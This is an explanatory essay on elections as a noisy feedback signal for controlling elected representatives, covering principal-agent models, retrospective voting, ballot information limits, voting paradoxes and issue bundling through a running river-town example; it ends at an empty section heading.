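# Elections as a noisy feedback signal for controlling representatives

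## Voters as principals, representatives as agents

Citizens in a representative democracy leave most public decisions to elected officials, and every few years they vote on whether to keep them. Political scientists and economists often study this arrangement as a relationship between a principal, who delegates a task, and an agent, who carries it out. Voters are the principals of a mayor or a member of parliament, just as shareholders are the principals of a company's managers. James Fearon's *Electoral Accountability and the Control of Politicians* (1999) defines person A as accountable to person B if A is understood to have an obligation to act on B's behalf and B has some power to reward or punish A for how A does so.

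CORE Econ's textbook chapter *Citizens and elected leaders as principals and agents* describes a principal who wants the agent to act in a certain way, or to have a certain attribute, but cannot guarantee either through a binding contract.

The mayor of a river town might be responsible for maintaining the embankments, sluice gates and pumps that prevent flooding. Residents rarely see this work, and from the road a neglected pump looks the same as a sound one. The mayor can therefore spend the maintenance money on a new market square, or on a contract for a friend, and perhaps nobody will notice for years. Economists call it moral hazard when an agent can act against the principal's interest because the principal does not fully see what the agent does.

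Another problem arises before the mayor has done anything. Both candidates promise to look after the embankments, but only one is competent and would do the work with nobody watching, and voters cannot tell which. This problem is called adverse selection, and the hidden, lasting trait, such as competence or honesty, is called the politician's type. Timothy Besley's *Paying Politicians* combines both problems in one model, where "congruent" politicians share the voters' objectives and "dissonant" ones gain privately by departing from them.

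### What a dry street tells a voter

Voters know whether the town flooded. The signal is the part of that information that depends on the incumbent (the politician now in office). The rest is noise, such as how much rain fell upstream and what state the last mayor left the pumps in. Feedback is information about the results of an action that returns to whoever acted and can change what they do next. An election is feedback in this sense, and noise can enter between the mayor's work and what voters observe, and again between what they observe and how they vote.

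An example with invented numbers shows how weak the signal can be. Suppose that flood defences fail in one year out of a hundred if the mayor maintains them and in five if the mayor neglects them, and that a voter starts a four-year term thinking diligence and neglect equally likely. The chance of four years without a flood is about 96 percent with diligence and 81 percent with neglect, so after a term without a flood the voter should raise the chance of diligence only from 50 to 54 percent. A flood is much more informative and should raise the chance of neglect to about 82 percent. But only about one term in nine will bring a flood, and a voter who then dismisses the mayor still has nearly a one-in-five chance of dismissing a diligent one.

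The mayor also relies on the town's engineers to run the pumps. In *Bureaucratic Quality and Electoral Accountability*, Tara Slough models a voter, a politician and a bureaucrat who helps produce public services. She uses the bureaucrat's role to explain evidence that making those services more visible only sometimes improves accountability. A resident who sees a broken sluice gate learns something about both the mayor and the engineers, but cannot easily tell how far each is responsible.

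### The election as an employment contract

CORE Econ lists three remedies for an employer who cannot watch a worker all day. The employer can pay more than the worker could earn elsewhere to make the job worth keeping, monitor the work, or replace the worker if the work is poor. Voters have a version of each in the salary and prestige of office, in a free press and the courts, and in elections, but they are badly equipped to act as employers.

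Voters cannot vary their representatives' pay with performance. According to Besley, the governor of California earned $165,000 around 2000 for presiding over a budget of $150 billion, while the governor of Montana earned about $84,000 for one of $3 billion. He finds no performance pay of the kind common in business anywhere in politics, and he sees good reasons for this. "Doing what voters want" is hard to write into a contract, officials learn to game numerical targets, and bonuses for measurable work draw effort away from other work. A mayor who earned a bonus for every kilometre of embankment repaired would repair the easy kilometres. The economist Bryan Caplan, writing on Econlib (2008), blames the voters, who he says give their agents "grossly suboptimal incentives" and then complain about the results. He has a point, because performance that is too unclear to reward with pay is also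 hard to judge at the polls, though voters can at least act on impressions that no contract could state.

Voters can only keep or dismiss a representative. A mayor who skipped one inspection faces the same maximum penalty at the ballot box as one who sold city pumps for scrap, and excellent work earns the same reward, another term, as work that was just good enough.

There are also many principals, and they disagree. Residents of the low streets want higher embankments, while residents of the hill want lower taxes. Some principals also have more influence than others. CORE Econ gives the example of a tariff cut on clothing that would cost 500 clothing workers €2,000 a year each and save two million consumers €1 each. The total gain is twice the loss, but the workers will campaign against the cut and hardly any consumers will even send an email supporting it. The same chapter reports an experiment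 by the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman, in which an interest group asked 191 members of Congress to meet local constituents who had all donated to the member's campaign. Requests that did not mention the donations led to a meeting with the member or the chief of staff 2.4 percent of the time, compared with 12.5 percent for requests that did.

The election calendar also affects representatives' incentives. *Democracy, Accountability, and Representation* (Przeworski, Stokes and Manin, 1999) gives average terms of 3.7 years for legislatures and 3.9 for presidents. Embankments decay over decades, so a mayor who faces a vote in eighteen months has reason to prefer projects that residents will notice by then. One defence of fixed dates is that citizens who distrust their own passing moods may want to give a government some time before they judge it.

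Voting out a mayor also means electing a challenger whom voters haven't seen do the job, so they may sensibly keep a mayor they think mediocre. They may also trust a challenger too readily. Przeworski and colleagues cite Ecuador and Poland, where in a series of elections the challenger promised to expand the economy, won, switched to austerity, and then lost to a new challenger with the same promise.

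Finally, no contract binds voters to a retention rule, the standard by which they decide whether to re-elect an incumbent. They can base it on anything, including events unrelated to the incumbent's work, and can change it halfway through the term. This freedom may make corruption harder to prevent. *Corrupt Voting* (Levine, Weinschelbaum and Zurita, 2025) analyses a model of bribery in which elections offer no defence against corruption if voters cannot commit to a rule in advance. If they can commit to removing only the politicians they catch taking bribes, corrupt politicians turn down smaller bribes.

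### Mandate, punishment and selection

People disagree about what elections are for. On the mandate account, voters choose between programmes. If one candidate promises to raise the embankment by a metre and the other promises to cut taxes, the winner does what the majority voted for. Przeworski and colleagues accept that this can happen, for instance when politicians want what voters want, or when they want re-election and expect voters to reward the promised policy. But nothing compels politicians to keep their promises. When Przeworski and colleagues wrote, no democracy bound its representatives to follow voters' instructions, no national constitution allowed voters to recall a representative, and courts in several countries had rejected citizens' suits over broken promises.

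Leaving politicians this latitude can benefit voters. A new mayor may find the repair fund empty and do the town more good by dropping the promise than by keeping it. Residents who cannot see the town's accounts must then decide whether the mayor's explanation is honest or an excuse, and they can get it wrong in either direction.

The second account is sanctioning, in which the threat of removal makes the incumbent behave. It relies on retrospective voting: people vote on how things went under the incumbent, regardless of what the candidates now promise. Robert Barro and John Ferejohn built the first formal models of this idea. A numerical example from Przeworski and colleagues shows its appeal and its weakness. A government can follow a policy that suits good times or one that suits bad times. The right policy for the conditions gives voters 5 in good times and 3 in bad times, and gives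 the government slightly more than 1, its legitimate salary and perks. The wrong policy gives voters 3 in good times and 1 in bad times, and gives the government 3. Re-election is worth a further 2 to the government.

Voters who can see conditions demand 5 when conditions are good and 3 when they are bad. The government complies because doing so and being re-elected gives it slightly more than 1 plus 2, which is more than the 3 it could take by ignoring the voters' demand. Voters who cannot see conditions have to pick one standard, and no single standard works well in both cases. If they demand 5 and conditions are bad, the government cannot meet the standard, so it takes its 3 and leaves them with 1. If they demand 3 and conditions are good, the government follows the wrong policy, gives them 3 when it could have given 5, and still wins re-election.

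On the third account, selection, voters use elections to keep good types and remove bad ones. They may still judge past performance, because it is evidence of how a politician will perform in future. Przeworski and colleagues cite Larry Bartels's finding that a US president's past performance predicts future performance well. A retrospective vote can therefore express a wish either to select or to punish. These motives lead to different votes if, after a preventable flood, the mayor has plainly learned the lesson and the challenger looks no better. A voter who wants to select keeps the mayor, while one who wants to punish votes the mayor out so that future mayors will take the threat of removal seriously.

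Voters use the same vote to select representatives and to discipline them. James Madison wanted a constitution to find wise and virtuous rulers and then keep them virtuous, but Przeworski and colleagues point out that under the system he helped design, voters can pursue either goal only by sacrificing some of the other. If a promising challenger can sway voters, good conduct does less to secure the incumbent's re-election, so the incumbent has less reason to behave well. Fearon argues that voters mostly try to select good representatives.

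### Delegates, trustees and shared aims

An older dispute is about what a good representative should do when voters' wishes conflict with the representative's own judgement. A delegate follows the voters' wishes, while a trustee follows his or her own judgement. Edmund Burke defended the trustee's role in 1774, telling his electors in Bristol that a representative owes them his judgement and "betrays, instead of serving you, if he sacrifices it to your opinion". If a town wants a riverside promenade but the mayor believes the money should go into the embankment behind it, a mayor acting as a delegate builds the promenade.

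The philosopher Hanna Pitkin thought both sides were partly right, since a representative has to act independently and yet the represented must somehow be acting through him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* also reports Andrew Rehfeld's complaint that the two labels combine three separate questions: whose good the representative pursues, whose judgement he relies on, and how far the prospect of losing office affects what he does. A mayor might work for the good of the whole river valley, rely only on her own judgement, and still worry about losing the next election.

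Rehfeld's last question matters most for the control of politicians, and the political theorist Jane Mansbridge disagrees with much of the field on it. Mansbridge (2003), *Rethinking Representation*, describes one form of representation as "gyroscopic", meaning that representatives are guided by their own internal commitments. She develops the idea in Mansbridge (2008), *A 'Selection Model' of Political Representation*. She argues that people who discuss accountability usually assume that representatives and constituents have conflicting interests, so constituents must monitor and punish. But if a candidate already wants what the constituents want, and has a verifiable reputation for competence and honesty, they can elect that person and then do little monitoring. The more likely it is that their aims coincide, the more worthwhile it is to put effort into choosing well beforehand. This approach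 is most efficient when the representative faces unpredictable decisions, is hard to monitor and has to act flexibly, as a mayor managing a river does.

Representatives are still accountable on this model, in the sense that they explain what they did and why, and answer questions about it. Mansbridge also grants that real elections always mix the two motives. She proposes thinking of an election as having "selection at its core and sanctions at its periphery" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

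Dovi observes in *Measuring representation* (2016) that the selection model presupposes that representation is mainly a matter of getting the right people, with the right motivations, into politics. This is the adverse selection problem, and Mansbridge's condition of a verifiable reputation assumes that much of it is already solved. The economist James Buchanan held instead that theorists should model politicians as narrowly self-interested and look for improvement in better rules, never in morally superior people. Besley thinks selection deserves more weight than economists have given it, but reports an observation by Francesco Caselli and Massimo Morelli that the people with the strongest incentives to seek office may be the least fit to hold it. Mansbridge, in the model's defence, contends that political scientists dropped it after the 1970s even though the data seemed to favour it in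 many circumstances. Much of the disagreement depends on the empirical question of how often candidates' aims match those of their voters.

### Elections as a peaceful way to change rulers

The principal-agent view treats elections as a means of control, but control is arguably not their only purpose, or even their main one. Elections also confer legitimacy, because people may accept decisions they dislike if they had a part in choosing who made them. Elections also transfer power without a war. Przeworski (2024), in *Democracy*, counts 555 elections since the Second World War that led to a change of power, and 320 coups.

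The argument that elections keep the peace does not require voters to know anything. Przeworski's *Minimalist Conception of Democracy*, which defends a bare definition of democracy as the choice of rulers by competitive elections, describes an imaginary country that picks its government by tossing a coin. The winner takes a share *x*, more than half, of what there is to divide, and the loser gets 1 − *x* and a chance of winning later tosses. The loser accepts the result if 1 − *x* plus the value of those future chances exceeds what the loser could expect from a rebellion. By similar reasoning, the winner agrees to toss again when the term is up. The coin toss can therefore prevent bloodshed even though it gives rulers no incentive to govern well.

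Przeworski is more skeptical about legitimacy, and says he knows of no evidence that taking part in a vote makes people more willing to comply with its result. He thinks voting provides information that a coin toss doesn't. The count shows each side roughly how many people would oppose it in a fight, which discourages losers from rebelling and winners from taking too much. A mayor can learn this clearly from an election and still learn almost nothing about what residents think of the pumps.

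## How much a ballot can say about many policies

The mayor responsible for flood defences also sets the local tax rate, awards the bus contract and decides who may build on the flood plain. Residents judge all these policies through a single choice between candidates, which political scientists call bundling. Bundling loses information even when there is no noise. If residents watched every pump inspection and read every contract, they could still choose only one candidate, and their votes would not show which policies they approved of.

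### Bits per vote

In information theory, a bit is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely beforehand. A choice among *m* options carries at most log₂ *m* bits. A ballot that ranks all *m* candidates carries at most log₂(*m*!) bits, where *m*! is the number of possible orders. The table compares some ballots with a resident's opinions on 20 yes-or-no issues.

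| What the voter reports | Possible answers | Bits (at most) |
|---|---|---|
| One of two candidates | 2 | 1 |
| One of five candidates | 5 | 2.3 |
| A ranking of five candidates | 120 | 6.9 |
| A ranking of ten candidates | 3,628,800 | 21.8 |
| Views on 20 yes-or-no issues | 1,048,576 | 20 |
| Those views, plus the order of the issues by importance | about 2.6 × 10²⁴ | 81 |

A voter could express 20 yes-or-no opinions by picking one name only if the ballot listed more than a million candidates, one for each combination of opinions. A ranking of ten candidates can carry more than 20 bits of information, but that information is about the candidates rather than about individual policies, so a mayor who comes third on somebody's ballot cannot work out which of her positions put her there.

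Real votes usually carry less information than these maximums. A resident who backs the same party nine times out of ten conveys only about 0.47 bits per vote on average, because the choice is mostly predictable. Adding voters doesn't help much either. A hundred thousand ballots measure precisely what share of the town prefers each candidate, but no one can tell from the count alone whether the winner's supporters wanted her bus contract or merely tolerated it.

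### What the missing information can cost

Much of what a ballot leaves out may not matter. If residents care about only one issue, one bit could be enough. Computer scientists who study voting therefore use another measure, distortion, which compares the candidate a voting rule picks with the best one available. Suppose that each voter places a value on having each candidate in office, and that each voter's values add up to 1, so that nobody counts for more than anybody else. A candidate's welfare is the sum of the values that all voters place on that candidate. Then

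distortion = the largest possible value of (welfare of the best candidate ÷ welfare of the winner),

where "largest possible" covers every set of values the voters might have. A rule with a distortion of 1 always picks the best candidate.

A town of 1,000 residents is choosing between two candidates, A and B. Half the residents value both candidates at about 1/2 but very slightly prefer A. The other half value B at 1 and A at 0. The vote is 500 to 500, and the town's tie-break favours A. Electing A gives the town a total welfare of about 500 × 1/2 = 250, while electing B would have given it about 250 + 500 = 750, so the town gets about a third of the welfare it could have had. A different tie-break would not solve the problem, because the same ballots could have come from a town where A's supporters were the ones with the strong preference.

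With two candidates, majority voting can't do worse than this. At least half the voters prefer the winner, and each of them values the winner at 1/2 or more. The winner therefore has at least a quarter of all the value in the town, and the loser has at most three quarters.

More candidates make the worst case much worse. Suppose ten candidates get 100 votes each and A again wins the tie. A's supporters value every candidate at 0.1, with a very slight preference for A. B's supporters value B at 1. Every other voter values their own favourite and B at 1/2 each, with a very slight preference for the favourite. A's welfare is then 10 and B's is 10 + 100 + 400 = 510, or 51 times as much. With *m* candidates, the same construction gives a ratio of *m*²/2 + 1. Mandal, Procaccia and colleagues (2019) report in *Efficient and Thrifty Voting by Any Means Necessary* that the distortion of plurality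 voting, in which each voter names one candidate and the most-named candidate wins, grows as *m*².

Rankings would help in the ten-candidate town, where 800 ballots would list B second, but they don't solve the problem in general. For every deterministic rule, meaning one that always picks the same winner from the same ballots, it is possible to construct another town in which the rule fails about as badly. Mandal and colleagues cite a proof that the distortion of any deterministic rule based on rankings grows at least as fast as *m*². A ranking shows the order of a voter's preferences but not their strength, so two voters can hand in identical ballots even if one hardly cares and the other cares about nothing else.

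Asking voters even roughly how strongly they support a candidate helps. Under one of Mandal and colleagues' rules, voters name their favourite and tick one of two boxes to show whether they value that candidate above or below a threshold, which is about 0.32 with ten candidates. The rule counts each vote as the highest value in its band and elects the candidate with the highest total. In the ten-candidate town, A's supporters would tick the lower box, A would score about 32 against 100 for each rival, and the town would elect somebody with at least 60 units of welfare. B would then provide at most 8.5 times as much welfare as the winner, rather than 51 times. With this extra bit, distortion grows as *m*√*m* rather than *m*². If voters give every candidate a rough rating, and the number of bands grows slowly as candidates are added, distortion stays below a fixed limit however many candidates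 stand. When there are many candidates, such a ballot takes fewer bits than a full ranking.

These results assume that voters report their values honestly. A resident who knows that a tick in the upper box counts for more has an obvious reason to tick it. This may be one reason voters are so rarely asked to report their values in public elections.

### Winning the election and losing every issue

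Voters can get a poor bundle even if they care equally about every issue and always choose the candidate who agrees with them more often. Suppose parties X and Y take opposite positions on the embankment, taxes and buses, and five residents hold these views:

| Resident | Embankment | Taxes | Buses | Votes for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | X | X | Y | X |
| 2 | X | Y | X | X |
| 3 | Y | X | X | X |
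| 4 | Y | Y | Y | Y |
| 5 | Y | Y | Y | Y |
| Majority | Y, 3 to 2 | Y, 3 to 2 | Y, 3 to 2 | X, 3 to 2 |

X wins the election although most residents side with Y on every issue. This is the strong form of the Ostrogorski paradox, named after the political scientist Moisei Ostrogorski. *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory* (2014) defines the simplest form as one in which most voters support a party that is in the minority on most issues. Nine of the fifteen opinions in the table favour Y, but six of them belong to two residents who agree with Y on all three issues, one more than was needed to win their votes. The six opinions that favour X are split evenly among the other three residents, so X wins all three of their votes. A party can win most districts with a minority of the votes in the same way.

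If residents value a party by the share of issues on which they agree with it, X delivers 6/15 of the possible agreement and Y would have delivered 9/15, so the winner is worse by a factor of 1.5. In a large town with many issues, the factor can approach 3, for the same reason as with the two candidates above. X can win with the support of just over half the residents, each of whom agrees with it on just over half the issues, so it may match only a little over a quarter of all opinions. It cannot win with less than a quarter, which explains Wagner's rule of three-fourths: if the majorities on the separate issues average at least 75 percent, the party that holds the majority position on all of them cannot lose to its exact opposite.

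If the town split the bundle into three referendums, Y's position would win each one by 3 to 2, but residents 1, 2 and 3 would each be on the losing side twice. Most of the town would then disagree with most of the results. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe described this possibility, now called Anscombe's paradox, in her 1976 paper *On Frustration of the Majority by Fulfilment of the Majority's Will*. Baharav, Constantinescu and Wattenhofer (2025), in *Condorcet Winners and Anscombe's Paradox Under Weighted Binary Voting*, use the same five voters to point out that Y's whole programme would fail if the town then put it to a single vote.

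What "the majority" in the town wants therefore depends on whether we count votes on each issue, which favours Y, or satisfied residents, which favours X. Baharav and colleagues prove that a compromise always exists if all voters agree on how much each issue matters. Some programme will then win or tie a vote against the programme that takes the opposite position on every issue, and will also follow the majority on issues that carry more than half the total importance. If voters weigh the issues in even two different ways, such a compromise may not exist, and every programme that wins or ties such a vote may be very far from the issue-by-issue majority.

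### Why competing candidates may leave the majority's view unserved

The party positions in that example were fixed. Even if ambitious politicians can change their positions, there may be no winning candidate who promises to ban building on the flood plain when 70 percent of residents want the ban. *Issue unbundling via citizens initiatives* (Besley and Coate, 2008) gives three reasons for this, all of which depend on voters having one vote for a bundle of issues. In its model, two parties each put up a candidate, and the winner decides both the level of public spending, which most voters care about, and a regulation, which matters less to them.

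Sometimes hardly any voters choose a candidate based on the regulation. The issue of spending then decides the election, and the members who choose each party's candidate can pick somebody who shares their own view of the regulation without losing votes. The regulation follows the view of the winning party's members. The majority of citizens gets the regulation it wants only if the party whose members agree with it happens to win on spending.

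A minority of single-issue voters can do more damage to the majority's chances. Suppose that 700 of the town's 1,000 voters want the flood-plain ban and 300 oppose it, and that 60 of the opponents, mostly landowners and builders, vote only on this issue. The other 940 vote on taxes and split evenly. If one candidate supports the ban and the other opposes it, the opponent wins by 530 to 470. Both candidates therefore oppose the ban, even though 70 percent of voters want it. The 700 could win easily if they voted on the ban, but they care more about taxes. In the technical appendix to *Issue Unbundling via Citizens' Initiatives*, the majority has zero chance of getting its way on the regulation in a case like this. This result requires that the minority be large enough to tempt both parties and that party members care enough about winning on spending.

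Besley and Coate's remaining reason is that an organised interest group can contribute to the campaigns of candidates who take its side, and the contributions win over voters who pay little attention to policy. Both parties then move towards the group for the same reason that they moved towards the landowners. A citizens' initiative, which lets people put one law on the ballot by itself, gives the majority back some chance of getting its way in both situations. Matsusaka finds that policy matches majority opinion more often in American states that allow initiatives.

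Votes in the US Senate offer some evidence that single-issue voters influence politicians. *The tyranny of the single-minded*, by Bouton, Conconi and colleagues, predicts that politicians will vote as they prefer early in a term and move towards intense minorities as re-election approaches. It examines senators' votes on gun control, the environment and reproductive rights, and finds that Democratic senators voted in a more pro-gun direction when an election was near.

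Electricity regulation allows a more direct comparison because some American states elect their utility regulators, while in others politicians appoint them. Under appointment, electricity prices become one of many issues on which voters judge a governor or legislature. Besley and Coate (2003), in *Elected Versus Appointed Regulators*, argue that parties then have reason to please the industry, since few voters choose a governor based on electricity prices. A candidate for regulator, they argue, has few other issues to campaign on and does best by siding with consumers. Besley (2002), summarizing this research, reports that among 40 states that kept one system from 1960 to 1997, those with elected regulators had lower residential prices, by about $60 per household a year. They also had more power cuts, perhaps because low prices discouraged companies from investing in the network. Besley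 cautions that states choose their own systems, so some other difference between them could explain the gap.

The power cuts suggest that the majority's preferred policy on one issue is not always the best policy overall. Bundling can even lead to higher welfare than separate majority votes, because it gives weight to how strongly people feel. If the 60 landowners each stand to lose a livelihood and the 700 only mildly prefer open fields, welfare may be higher without the ban. But the voters who swing an election on one issue may have less at stake in total than everyone else, as the clothing workers who campaign against a tariff cut do. Baharav and colleagues mention two schemes meant to record intensity more evenly. Storable voting lets people save votes for the elections they care about most, and quadratic voting gives each person a budget of credits to buy votes with. Both schemes also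 deter exaggeration, because votes or credits spent on the flood plain can't be used on taxes.

### Why the usual loss is smaller

Distortion describes the worst case, which can be a poor guide to choosing a voting system. A town that picked one of *m* candidates at random would get on average 1/*m* of all the value in the town, so its distortion could never exceed *m*. By this standard, a lottery among ten candidates is better than a plurality election. With two candidates, a coin toss has a distortion of 2 and majority voting has a distortion of 3. Yet the coin toss does worst when everybody wants the same candidate, and majority voting always elects that candidate.

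The Ostrogorski paradox also depends on an unlucky arrangement of opinions. If five voters each chose a side on three issues by tossing a coin, 32,768 tables of opinions would be equally likely. In 120 of them, about 0.4 percent, one party would win the election while the other had the majority on every issue. But the milder form, in which the winner is in the minority on at least two of the three issues, would occur in about 18 percent.

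Real opinions are not random, however. *Computing the Best Policy That Survives a Vote* (2023) reports that Anscombe's paradox cannot occur if no two voters differ on more than about 41 percent of the issues. Agreement that broad is unlikely in a divided town. A more plausible condition, called single-switch preferences, also rules out the Ostrogorski paradox when voters agree on how much each issue matters. Roughly, the condition holds if the issues can be ordered, with some reworded so that yes becomes no, so that each voter's answers change at most once along the order. One can then work out all of a voter's opinions from where the answers change and in which direction.

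Politics often comes close to having a single line of this kind. McMurray (2019), in *Why the Political World is Flat*, cites research in which one left-right dimension correctly predicts almost 90 percent of votes in the US Congress and accounts for about 80 percent of voters' opinions. If a resident's side of politics predicts each of 20 opinions with 80 percent accuracy, a candidate from that side will match about 16 of them, compared with 10 for a candidate chosen at random. In such a town, one bit is enough to predict most of a resident's opinions, even though it leaves out most of the detail. The 80 percent figure probably overstates somewhat how much a ballot can convey, because on an issue where nearly everyone agrees, a guess will usually be right without knowing the voter's politics.

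McMurray also proposes a reason why the same issues go together. In his model, voters all want whatever is best for society but disagree about what that is. Somebody who thinks government spending can end a recession will probably think that lower interest rates can help too, since both beliefs follow from the same view of the economy. Two candidates could bundle these issues in any direction, with one supporting both kinds of stimulus and the other neither, or with each supporting a different one. But if opinions on the two issues have any positive correlation, only two equilibria remain, and only one is stable. In the stable one, the candidates bundle the issues the same way voters' opinions do, which is also the efficient way to bundle them. As support, McMurray cites evidence that one dimension also captures nearly 90 percent of the policy positions of eighty parties in seventeen countries,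 and that opinions in China have a similar structure without competitive elections.

His argument is a good answer to the fear that parties bundle issues arbitrarily, but a weaker one to Besley and Coate, in whose account minorities get their way because they care more about an issue than others do. And if even a weak correlation leads candidates to bundle two issues as though they were perfectly linked, a resident who wants low taxes and a high embankment may find that no candidate offers both.

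Candidates are easier to judge when their positions come in predictable bundles. *Representative Social Choice* (Qiu, 2024) treats representation, both in elections and in the training of AI models, as a sampling problem in which a limited number of opinions on a limited number of issues has to stand for everything the population wants. Its main result is that the number of opinions needed grows with the variety of programmes candidates can put together, and roughly quadruples each time the acceptable error is halved. Candidates who can combine positions freely may fit their message to a few flagship issues and do as they like on the rest. A candidate bound to a familiar party programme has less room to do so, and a voter who knows her position on taxes can make a fair guess at her position on bus services.

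Electoral systems also affect how much harm bundling does. *Issue-bundling*, an experimental study, contrasts two-party systems with multi-party ones, where working-class voters who favour the welfare state and hold conservative moral views can choose a Christian Democratic party that shares both positions. Parliaments may reduce the problem even with only two parties. King's College London's *Forget the big picture* describes research on voters who elect one member of a legislature rather than a single ruler. Their choice affects policy only if their member tips the majority on some issue, so it makes sense for them to vote on that issue alone. This pushes parties towards the majority view on each issue separately. The argument assumes that voters can tell which issue their district might decide, and that members vote on each issue as they promised. Where parties must form a coalition, they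 bargain after the election over a new bundle that no voter had a chance to choose.

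## Models in which voters punish poor performance

Even if the residents of the river town agreed on everything, so that a single ballot could express all they want, they would still have to get the mayor to do it. In the earliest formal models of electoral control, voters agree in this way, and the question is how much they can achieve by threatening to vote the incumbent out.

### Re-election as the only restraint

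*The Control of Politicians* (Barro, 1973) models citizens who all have the same income and tastes, so they agree on how much the government should spend. The office-holder shares their tastes but also earns what Barro calls political income, a share of whatever the government overpays its suppliers. For example, a builder who charges too much for an embankment can repay the mayor with campaign contributions or a promise of future employment. Higher spending creates more of these opportunities, so a mayor who faces no election spends more than residents want. Voters can't solve this by choosing a more honest mayor, because all candidates in the model would behave the same way.

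Voters therefore set a ceiling on spending and re-elect only a mayor who stays below it. The mayor can ignore the ceiling, take as much as possible now and go back to an ordinary job, or take less now and keep the office. For a mayor who wants one more term, staying below the ceiling pays if

*M* − *P* < *d* × (*M* + *S* − *w*).

Here *M* is the most political income the mayor could take in a year, *P* is the amount possible under the ceiling, *S* is the salary, *w* is the pay in an ordinary job, and *d* is the value today of one euro received a term later. The left side is what the mayor gives up now. The right side is what the mayor would lose next term by being out of office. Voters do best by lowering the ceiling until the two sides are almost equal, unless they reach their ideal level of spending first. The mayor's political income is then about

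*P* = (1 − *d*) × *M* + *d* × (*w* − *S*).

If mayors serve four-year terms, earn a salary equal to ordinary pay and discount the future by 5 percent a year, they keep about 18 percent of the maximum they could take. Even though voters see exactly how much a mayor spends, they cannot push this figure lower, because the mayor would then prefer to take everything and leave office.

A higher salary reduces *P* because officeholders have more to lose if they are voted out. Barro concludes that voters should usually pay more than the minimum needed to attract candidates. At that minimum, holding office is worth no more than an ordinary job, so officeholders have no reason to fear removal.

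### The last term

In Barro's model, a mayor who plans to retire at the end of the term takes the full *M*, because there is no re-election to lose. The number of terms remaining does not affect voters' control over a politician as long as there are at least two, but in the last term they have none. Term limits therefore hurt voters in this model, because they make last terms more common. Researchers have used term limits to test whether politicians behave worse when they cannot run again.

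Barro discusses two remedies. The first, from the economists Gary Becker and George Stigler, is a pension that the office-holder receives only if the last term was satisfactory. The second relies on political parties, which outlast their members and can reward a good final term with an appointment.

Ferejohn (1986), in *Incumbent performance and electoral control*, points out that without some such remedy the problem can spread to earlier terms. If everyone knows which term will be the mayor's last, voters should refuse to re-elect the mayor to it. The term before then becomes the last in practice, so the mayor has no reason to behave well in that term either, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier term. Ferejohn avoids this by assuming that there is no known final term, and suggests thinking of the competitors as parties that last indefinitely and discipline their own office-holders.

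### How long a term should be

With a shorter term, the mayor would lose office sooner after misbehaving and so would give that loss more weight. In the example above, two-year terms would cut the mayor's political income from 18 to about 10 percent of the maximum. If elections cost nothing, Barro's voters would review the mayor continuously.

Elections take money and voters' time, so the best term length balances these burdens against voters' loss of control over politicians when terms are longer. For a rough estimate, Barro assumes that an election costs about $5 per voter and that politicians could take at most $20 to $40 per voter each year, or half that at the level of spending voters want. These assumptions give a best term of two to three years. Under his formula, elections that cost four times as much would justify terms almost twice as long.

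These figures are only illustrative. They also imply that voters should probably charge politicians for holding office instead of paying them. A more serious limitation is that Barro's model assumes voters know immediately how the mayor is doing. Voters who have to judge by results may learn very little from a short term in office.

### When the mayor knows more than the voters

The voters in Ferejohn's model see results but not the work behind them. They ignore campaign promises because all politicians in it have the same abilities and aims, so voters can predict how any of them would behave in office. Ferejohn quotes a Kansas farmer's question, "But what have you done for me lately?", to sum up how such voters decide.

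Each term follows the same steps:

1. The mayor sees the circumstances, *θ*. A high *θ* might stand for a dry year with sound equipment, and a low one for a wet year with old pumps.
2. The mayor chooses an effort, *a*, which has a cost *c*(*a*).
3. Voters see performance, which is *a* × *θ*, but neither part separately.
4. Voters keep the mayor if performance is at least a standard, *K*, and otherwise elect an identical replacement.

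A mayor who wants to meet the standard needs an effort of exactly *K*/*θ*. Doing more would earn no extra reward. Falling just short would be as bad as doing nothing, so a mayor who isn't going to meet the standard does no work at all. Let *D* be the value today of starting the next term in office instead of out of it. The mayor meets the standard if

*c*(*K*/*θ*) ≤ *D*.

The current term's salary does not appear in this compliance condition because the mayor receives it either way. If each unit of effort lowers the mayor's payoff by one unit, the condition becomes *θ* ≥ *K*/*D*, so the mayor works when circumstances are good enough and otherwise gives up.

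The following table shows what this means for voters when *D* is 1 and *θ* is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

| Standard *K* | How often the mayor meets it | Average performance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 75% of terms | 0.19 |
| 0.50 | 50% | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | 25% | 0.19 |
| 1.00 | never | 0 |

The mayor usually meets a standard that is too low, but with little work, and seldom tries to meet one that is too high. The voters in Przeworski and colleagues' example of good and bad times face the same choice. Even the best standard for the mayor fails half the time. Every mayor voters dismiss has done nothing, but only because circumstances meant that meeting the standard would have taken too much work.

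A more valuable office gives voters more control. If *D* rises to 2, the best standard rises from 0.5 to 1 and average performance doubles to 0.5. The mayor still meets the standard in half of all terms, so the gain comes from the higher standard.

By contrast, the chance of a comeback weakens voters' control. In a pure two-party system, the losing party returns as soon as the other one fails, so it has less to lose by being voted out. Ferejohn therefore finds that voters have more control when several small parties compete, or when they hold individual politicians responsible and never take back one who failed. He expects this result to hold only if parties do not develop reputations, but reputation is one of the main reasons real voters consider parties.

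### Why voters might become more lenient

The table treats *D* as fixed, but the value of next term's office depends on how hard it will be to keep. Ferejohn overlooked part of this effect and concluded that voters should use the same standard in every term. Gieczewski and Li (2023) correct the mistake in *Incumbent performance and electoral control*, a comment named after his paper. If voters lower the standards for later terms, the office becomes more valuable and the mayor will work harder now to keep it, so voters can demand more at the start.

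In the example with evenly spread circumstances and no comebacks, the best sequence of standards gives the mayor a 50 percent chance of re-election at first. The chance rises to 62 percent in the next term and then gradually approaches 68 percent. Gieczewski and Li find that, under some further assumptions, Ferejohn's conclusions about valuable offices and comebacks still hold after the correction.

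Ferejohn's voters look only at the latest term. In *Political Accountability Under Moral Hazard* (Acharya, Lipnowski and Ramos, 2022), voters can use the politician's whole record. This helps them whenever politicians dislike effort so much, or are so impatient, that a fixed standard cannot get full effort from them. Under the best rule, voters dismiss a newcomer who fails in the first term. Each success makes the politician's job more secure, and voters may forgive a later failure. After enough successes in a row, the politician has the job for life and stops making an effort.

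Voters accept this because the prospect of a safe job makes newcomers work hard. A town with an idle, unbeatable mayor may therefore have been following a sensible rule. But the rule requires voters to keep rewarding someone who no longer does anything for them. Acharya and colleagues also consider voters who would break a promise once a better arrangement was available. Politicians then never become completely safe, but those with good records are still more secure and work less.

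### Playing residents against one another

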